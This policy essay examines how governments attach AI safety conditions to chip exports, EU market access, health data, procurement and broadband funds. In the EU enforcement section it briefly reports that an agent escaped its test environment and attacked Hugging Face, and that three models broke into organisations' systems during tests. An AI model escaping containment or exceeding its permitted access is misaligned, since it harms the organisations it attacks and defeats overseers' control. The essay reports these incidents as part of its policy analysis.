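BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such services. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without the Act (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

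BIS also announced that a 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it told violators to report themselves. Many operators had read the rule differently. Reinterpreting an old rule may catch some people who knowingly evaded it, but careful companies also learn that following the published guidance may not protect them.

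### The UAE's position under both 2026 rules

Holland & Knight lists a "new" licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, while The Legal 500 says the November rule preserves the favourable treatment the UAE received in July. The Legal 500's description is closer to what changed in practice.

The July rule had kept the UAE's licence requirement in force partly through a worldwide requirement that came from the Diffusion Rule. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE in the regulations to keep the country's licence requirement in force. Most buyers' obligations did not change.

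Recipients on the July list still need no licence for ordinary imports. Other buyers in the UAE need one, and BIS presumes that it will approve their applications. The limit on serving Chinese companies applies to everyone, because being on the list does not exempt a recipient from rules about forbidden uses. G42 can therefore import thousands of chips without a licence, but its supplier would need one if it knew that G42 planned to rent the equivalent of 800 H100s to a company from Shanghai.

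### Looser limits for chips that can prove where they are

Some proposals would add security features to the chips and relax the export limits for buyers who accept them. One such feature is a location check, in which a trusted computer at a known site sends the chip a coded message, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of that computer.

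Faster licensing could be a valuable reward. Suppose a data centre has $1 billion tied up while it waits six months for a licence. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, the wait costs about $50 million. A location check that adds $100 to each of 35,000 chips would cost $3.5 million, so the operator should accept it in return for immediate approval.

The location check would make it easier to detect chips that had been moved to another country. It would not identify the user, so a chip that stayed in Singapore would pass even if a banned company rented it from abroad. The check's credibility would depend on how the government handled chips that stopped replying. Some would have failed or lost their connection, so an inspector would have to visit before anyone imposed a penalty.

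Chipmakers bear most of the adoption cost, although buyers receive the reward. The SIA (2026), the American chip industry's association, opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make on-chip mechanisms compulsory. It calls the mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, and warns that they could reduce trust in American products. The industry has an interest in selling chips with fewer restrictions, but the engineering worry is reasonable because a hardware flaw may be impossible to repair after delivery. Foreign buyers may also fear that a location check will become a remote off switch.

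Making the feature optional answers part of this objection. If buyers who accept it get larger or faster shipments, chipmakers can test it on a few willing customers first. If it fails, the government can return those customers to ordinary licensing.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computing power and can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The November rule now requires chip suppliers to ask for a form of this check abroad.

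A foreign provider has a strong incentive to comply because it needs more chips. Suppose it expects to earn $500 million from its next shipment and could make $60 million by secretly serving a forbidden customer. If it would certainly lose the shipment when caught, it should refuse the customer as long as the chance of being caught is above 12 per cent. If the government forgave half of the providers it caught, that chance would have to be above 24 per cent.

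Checking every customer would be expensive and intrusive, but a provider can spare most of them, including students and small businesses, by investigating only those that rent on the scale of 758 H100s all year. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, such a customer would pay about $13 million, which would easily cover a thorough look at its owners.

Detection is harder when ownership is hidden or a customer uses several unrelated providers, none of which sees the total. A regulator could combine the providers' reports, though this would reduce commercial privacy somewhat. Providers, like the auditors in Gujarat, are paid by the customers they check, so a regulator should recheck a random sample of each provider's large customers.

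The rule has a large gap because it covers only data centres abroad and does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips inside the United States. This makes some sense for enforcement, since American officials can get a court order against a provider in Virginia more easily than against one in Johor. But a customer that is too dangerous to use 800 chips in Malaysia is still dangerous when it uses them in Virginia.

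### Access in return for safety practices

A government could go further and offer chips in return for safer AI development. For example, it could give a larger chip allowance to data centres that accept very large training runs only from developers that let outside experts test their models for dangerous abilities.

Such a safety condition could start far above the November threshold, exempting most customers, and still cover the largest training runs. Laws often treat a model as especially powerful if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It would take 758 H100s more than ten years to perform that many, working on 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A developer that wants to finish in three months would need over 30,000 H100s.

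The reward would be large for a developer outside the United States that cannot get enough chips elsewhere. BIS would find it harder to make the offer credible, because it has never made one like it and has already abandoned two programmes that promised easier access in return for good security. A developer would want the terms in a licence that lasts several years and lists the reasons for which it could be ended.

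Some safety practices are easier to check than others. A provider can measure the size of a training run, and an inspector can confirm that outside testers had access to the model and delivered a report before release. It is much harder to tell whether the tests were good or whether the developer took the results seriously. A condition such as "adopt a safety policy" would invite compliance on paper only, because a company can write one in a week. It would be better to begin with steps that produce evidence, such as secure storage of the weights, notice before a large training run, and access for testers the developer did not choose.

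Accepting the conditions could also be expensive for developers. If testing delays a model by two months, the developer loses sales and may fall behind a rival that bought its chips without conditions. Exporting countries could reduce this problem by imposing the same conditions on every large buyer, but their own developers would still have an advantage unless domestic law imposed equivalent duties.

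### Limits of the lever

Buyers may turn to other suppliers. Analysts cited by Silicon say that American restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and manufacturing equipment. As with shrimp, the threat of losing access is only as strong as the restricted product's advantage over the next best one. G42 gave up Huawei, and Humain has publicly promised not to buy its equipment, so for them that advantage was large in 2024 and 2025. It will shrink if Chinese chips improve, and each extra condition offsets some of it. The United States therefore has reason to ask for a few important safety measures and to drop conditions that mainly serve American industry.

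Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, in three years 758 H100s will do what takes about 6,000 today. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it will cover more ordinary businesses. Chip conditions are therefore better suited to controlling the newest and largest systems, which still need a great deal of computing, than to controlling abilities that were advanced three years ago.

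Some chips will always be diverted, because they are small and valuable and may change hands several times before anyone installs them. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men over false statements about where AI servers would end up. Controls can still be useful if they make diverted chips scarce, expensive and hard to maintain, since large training runs need tens of thousands of chips working together.

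Fines may be too small to deter the most profitable sales. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China worth $126 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. If half the sale price is profit, the chance of such a fine must exceed 25 per cent for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The fine also came about four years after the shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022. Prison sentences and the loss of future licences add to the deterrent, but more inspectors would probably help more than a slightly larger fine.

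The exporting government may waive its own terms for financial or diplomatic reasons. When BIS eased the UAE's controls in July 2026, it cited the country's military support and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. These are legitimate interests, and a friendly government may well guard the chips better. But if G42 later breaks a security rule, cutting it off could put the investment and the alliance at risk, which makes the threat less credible. The World Bank had the same difficulty with borrowers close to the United States. Publishing the terms and suspending shipments automatically after specified breaches would make a waiver harder to hide.

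Finally, export conditions give the United States no leverage over American developers at home, who train many of the most capable models and need no export licence to install chips there. BIS has some influence over their projects abroad, but it did not require safety testing when it gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and X.AI free access to chips in the UAE. It could add that condition at any time, though a company that disliked it could build the data centre in the United States instead.

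## Attaching safety conditions to AI markets, data and public money

American AI developers don't need an export licence to install chips at home, but they want customers in Europe, and some want government contracts or hospital records to train on. Governments can withhold all three. The EU has gone furthest, by making safety duties a condition of selling advanced models in its 27 countries.

### Selling a model in the EU

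The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Since August 2025, a developer that sells one in the EU has had to keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on it about the model's capabilities and limits. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ figure in several American laws. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these developers must test for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt them.

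The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework stating which risks it would accept. It has to consider four in particular: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well, and reports the results to the EU's AI Office by the time of release.

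A one-page policy would fail this test, but a long, lenient one might pass. The developer proposes its own limits on acceptable risk and usually chooses the outside evaluators. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has to decide whether those limits are reasonable without an international standard to compare them with, like those ICAO sets for aviation.

A developer does not need permission before it starts selling. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can itself evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

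Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of AI services a year, including $7.5 billion in the EU, and proper testing would cost it $300 million in fees and delayed sales. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, which deters the developer from skipping the tests only if the chance of that fine is above 20 per cent. If a six-month withdrawal from the EU would cost $2 billion in profit, a 15 per cent chance of withdrawal would be enough. But a withdrawal would also cut off European hospitals and businesses that had broken no rules, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would order one.

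### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its new powers just after a series of accidents. In mid-July an agent built on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports.

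In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates these into two groups. One went to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The other went to an undisclosed number of developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Some reports give the impression that the office questioned the 30-odd companies about safety, but their number is evidence of missing paperwork more than of dangerous models.

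On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and it does not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model under these rules by early December. Four months is too short to call that weak enforcement. The EU gave governments years to respond to its fishing warnings.

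The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying on developers' claims, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. This could matter more than the fines because it would let officials repeat a company's tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, who may know about tests that a company left out of its report.

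The summer's accidents also showed a limit of conditions on market access. The escaped models were being tested, and losing access to the EU market is no threat to a company that never sells a model there. The Act's duties cover a model's training, but only if the developer eventually puts it on the EU market. If a lab used its most capable model only internally, for example to design the next one, European rules would do little to constrain it.

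The EU has kept its timetable for model developers but postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. The EU moved most of them to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Companies and several governments had complained, correctly, that the technical standards were not ready. Some of them also wanted weaker rules.

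At the same time, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use them in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Outsiders can check compliance by using the system, and a system that produces such images breaks the ban whatever safety policy its maker has.

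### Disclosure or permission

American states have mostly required companies to disclose their safety practices. California's law came first, and New York and Illinois built on it, according to a California State Senate release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law.

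| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Main check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | State can sue over false statements or broken promises | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | State regulator | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus an annual audit | Independent auditors from 2028 | Signed July 2026 |
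| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations | Bill in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Bill introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

A company can satisfy California's law with a framework that promises little. The state can punish it for breaking its published promises, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them modest. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards and independent audits, because neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their commitments (ARI, 2026).

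That criticism is right about verification, but disclosure is more useful than it implies. A regulator that does not yet know what good testing looks like can learn from published frameworks, and an incident report gives it a reason to look more closely. Illinois could hardly have required auditors to check companies' safety frameworks before anyone had required companies to write them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, as a full licensing regime. If officials did nothing, a developer could not release its model, whereas under the EU's rules the model would stay on sale. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to supply whatever evidence officials want, as a borrower does with a prior action.

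Approval before release is especially valuable for models with downloadable weights, because a recall has almost no effect once thousands of people have copied them. With a chatbot, a government can still order the company to switch it off.

Licensing has its own weaknesses. Officials would face pressure to approve applications, as World Bank staff do. A large company would be waiting for the decision, and a foreign rival might be ahead. Officials would also need to define what makes a model safe. If they could not, they might approve any developer that had completed a list of tests, and the licence would certify little more than that the tests took place.

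MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent verification organisations, and much would therefore depend on who chooses and pays them. The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government evaluators. It is also the only one of the three to address the speed of development directly, by letting officials limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

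Testing before release has some support in both parties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have had the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

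Until Congress acts, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. These deadlines are easy to check, but the published terms don't make any benefit depend on meeting them, so a company that misses one loses only some goodwill.

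California may move first. In November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state has already passed laws on verification organisations and on a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

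### Do large markets set the standard for everyone?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through trade the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. The effect works best when the market is too large to abandon and separate versions are hard to make.

Parts of AI development fit that description well. A developer might spend a billion dollars training one model and sell it worldwide. If EU rules lead it to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, its customers in Brazil benefit from the same test. Better security for the model's weights also protects everyone. Opponents of state AI laws seem to expect a similar effect within the US. Members of Congress complained that New York's law made the state a "de facto national regulator",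 according to S&P Global.

Other safeguards are easy to vary by country. A developer can refuse certain requests from users in Paris and answer them in Houston, and several companies have kept features out of Europe altogether.

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in the spring of 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.
- Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European developers in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.
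- Apple kept most of its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming a competition law.

These disputes concerned privacy or competition, so none is a clear case of a company avoiding the AI Act's safety duties. Google and Apple also launched in Europe within months, so their delays may have been partly a bargaining tactic. The cases still show that a company can treat Europe separately when the product allows it. European customers then wait or go without, and complain to their own governments.

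Lobbying for a later start date costs companies less than leaving the European market. The rules for high-risk uses affect thousands of companies across Europe, including many European ones, and these companies won a delay. The rules for the most advanced models affect a small number of mostly American developers. Foreign developers have less influence over European governments, though they can ask Washington to press their case.

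The EU is more likely to change what developers do once, before release, than what they do separately for each customer. Its influence on pre-release practices is still hard to isolate, because the leading American developers had published safety frameworks before the code of practice existed, and California now requires such frameworks.

### Sending personal data abroad

For about 25 years, the EU has also controlled whether companies may send Europeans' personal data to other countries. If the Commission finds that a country protects personal data in a way "essentially equivalent" to EU law, it can issue an adequacy decision, which lets companies send data there as freely as within the EU. Without such a decision, companies need another legal basis, usually standard contract terms, and must check whether local law lets the recipient honour those terms.

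The prospect of an EU adequacy decision has changed laws abroad. South Korea's talks stalled because its data regulator was not independent enough. The country made the regulator independent in 2020 and received its decision in 2021. Japan added stricter rules for data arriving from Europe before its decision in 2019. Both governments had domestic reasons to modernise their privacy laws, but the timing and details of the changes closely match the EU's objections.

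The United States was a harder case, because European firms depended on American technology companies and the Commission wanted data transfers to continue. In 2000 it accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies certified that they followed a list of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour.

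The table shows what the United States offered after each ruling.

| Arrangement | What changed in the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour, 2000 | Companies certified their own compliance | Struck down in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield, 2016 | An ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance, and a law letting Europeans sue over some misuse of their records | Struck down in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | An executive order limiting surveillance to what is "necessary and proportionate", and a review court with binding powers | Upheld by the EU's General Court in 2025, then appealed |

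In the second ruling, the judges objected that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give orders to the intelligence agencies. The new review court directly addresses that objection, so the rulings did produce real concessions. But they did not lead Congress to change the surveillance statute at the centre of the dispute, which it renewed in 2018 and 2024. A president could also withdraw the executive order without asking Congress.

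The review court's work is almost impossible for outsiders to check, because it meets in secret and a person who complains never learns whether there was any surveillance. A separate American privacy board was supposed to review how the agencies followed the new rules, but in January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members and left it without a quorum. The General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, judging it on the facts as they stood in 2023. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed the next month to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements.

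Private complaints did much to enforce these conditions. The Commission had twice accepted American promises that the judges found inadequate, and without Schrems's complaints Safe Harbour might still be in place. A lender's board can forgive a breach if nobody else has the power to object. An AI regime could also let affected people challenge a decision to accept another country's safety rules.

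The threat to stop data transfers was still weaker than it looked. After each ruling, most companies switched to standard contracts and kept sending the data. In May 2023, almost three years after the second ruling, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers, but the new framework was in place before the order took effect.

### Health records and dangerous biology

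Public bodies hold data that AI developers cannot easily find elsewhere, such as decades of linked hospital records, and they already attach conditions to its use. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since 2025, will let researchers and companies apply for a permit to use health records, including to train AI. Most of the rules for such use start in March 2029. Applicants must state their purpose and work inside a secure computer system. They may not use the data to advertise, set insurance premiums or develop harmful products. Authorities can revoke the permit of anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from access for up to five years.

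This may be the easiest condition to verify, because the operator of the secure system can record every query and inspect whatever leaves it, including a trained model. A company that tries to copy the records will leave evidence, however good its written policy is. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers not to share generative AI models trained on its restricted human genetic data, because such models can reproduce parts of the records.

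These schemes protect the patients whose data is used, but their conditions don't cover whether the resulting model is safe for other people. A health authority could add such a condition, for instance by granting access to 500,000 scans only if the developer lets a hospital the authority chooses test the finished system on patients whose data wasn't used to build it. The hospital would count how many tumours the system missed, so a written promise to test would not be enough.

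Requiring a company that builds a scan reader to test it for help with cyberattacks would make less sense. A hospital's refusal to share data would barely affect developers of the largest general models, who rely mostly on text from the internet and licensed sources. Safety conditions are better suited to data about dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms because they feared misuse. A public database could release its most sensitive virus data only to laboratories that agree to secure any model they train on it. However, much of the older data is already public and can't be recalled.

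### Government contracts and research computing

A government can set safety terms for the products it buys without passing a law that applies to everyone. American agencies already do this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP. A provider must meet a detailed list of security controls, usually with an independent assessor's report, before agencies can use its service, and it must keep proving compliance afterwards. It is much harder for an assessor to establish whether an AI model might deceive its users than to test whether a cloud provider encrypts its data.

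The current federal terms for AI are mainly about political neutrality. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the guidance that followed in December, the minimum evidence of compliance is mostly documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, which a vendor could supply without changing the model.

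Sellers can set safety terms too, but a powerful buyer may reject them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the defence secretary as "still huffing" by July. Other developers may have concluded that strict terms could lose them government business.

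A purchasing condition also covers only what the government buys, unless the contract extends further. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts were worth up to $200 million per company, too little to pay for a large change in how a leading developer trains all its models. But a contract could require a company to share its test results for the model it sells to the government, and those results will usually apply to the commercial version too.

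Subsidised research computing reaches people with fewer alternatives. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot that began in 2024, gives academics time on powerful computers. Its first call for proposals favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. This supported research about safety, which is different from requiring every project to follow safe practices.

Strict conditions would make little sense for most of these users. An academic grant of 20,000 hours on one H100 provides roughly 3 × 10²² operations, so reaching 10²⁶ would take about 3,500 such grants. A university could reasonably ask ordinary users only to keep their accounts secure, and reserve expert review for projects on hazardous subjects such as virus design.

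A funder's conditions can cover more than the work it funds, and biology has a precedent. An American institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the agency's biosafety guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. A local committee must review the riskier experiments. An AI funder could likewise require a university to review all its hazardous AI projects. But a committee can approve forms without visiting a laboratory, so the funder would need to inspect a sample of the projects.

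Tax breaks can carry conditions too. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would restrict data-centre tax benefits to facilities that meet efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This condition is much easier to enforce than one on the safety of the models run there, because meters can measure electricity and water use.

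### Broadband money as a condition against regulation

The US government has also tried to use public money to discourage AI regulation. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme to bring fast internet to places without it. In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed that states taking this money should give up regulating AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said this forced states to choose between broadband and consumer protection (Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025)). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

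Trump then attempted something similar by executive order on 11 December 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to deny those states any BEAD money that is not for building networks. It also created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the order as protection against inconsistent and costly state rules. A small company may struggle to follow 50 different laws, and states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to S&P Global.

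The sums are large enough to influence a state. About $21 billion remained after the government approved every state's construction plan. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left, over ten times what it received for construction (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (KMUW, 2026) reports that Michigan has about half a billion dollars, which it hopes to spend on needs such as cheaper access and digital skills. The state cannot hire staff until it knows the rules.

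The terms of the offer have been much less clear than the amount of money. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, was due to explain by 11 March 2026 how states could use the funds and which states might be ineligible. It missed that date (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026) and then missed later ones. In September it allowed some of the money to go to a further round of construction but left the question of AI laws for "subsequent guidance" (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). The next day it said that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

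In the earlier inequality, p and q have both been close to zero. Every state is waiting for the money, whatever its AI laws, so repealing a law brings no payment. A governor also cannot tell which change would be enough to get the money.

States have mostly kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order, Illinois added audits in July 2026, and California passed its laws on verifiers and auditors in the autumn. Colorado retreated in May, when it replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. But the state was also facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and its governor had doubted the original law from the start. The broadband money may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence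 that it was the deciding factor.

A clearer condition from the same programme seems to have had more effect. It limits how far states can enforce rules on internet prices and net neutrality against companies that receive the programme's money. In 2025 a California lawmaker withdrew a bill on cheap internet plans, apparently because of NTIA's position (Community Networks, *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains*). In October 2026 consumer groups urged California to refuse $1.42 billion unless NTIA dropped the limit (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). The state's utility regulator wrote to NTIA about the limit, but the agency did not change its position (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

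Congress has used funding conditions to change state law before. In 1984 it told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5 per cent of their federal highway funds, rising to 10 per cent. Every state had complied by 1988. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987, partly because the condition was clear and related to road safety and the penalty was small enough to leave states a choice.

The AI condition is weaker on the first two points. "Onerous" has no settled meaning, and the administration has to argue that AI laws get in the way of rural broadband. The condition also rests on a president's order, whereas Congress wrote the highway condition into law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to override state law in this way. A court may never have to decide this, because a state can sue most easily once NTIA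 has refused to pay it.
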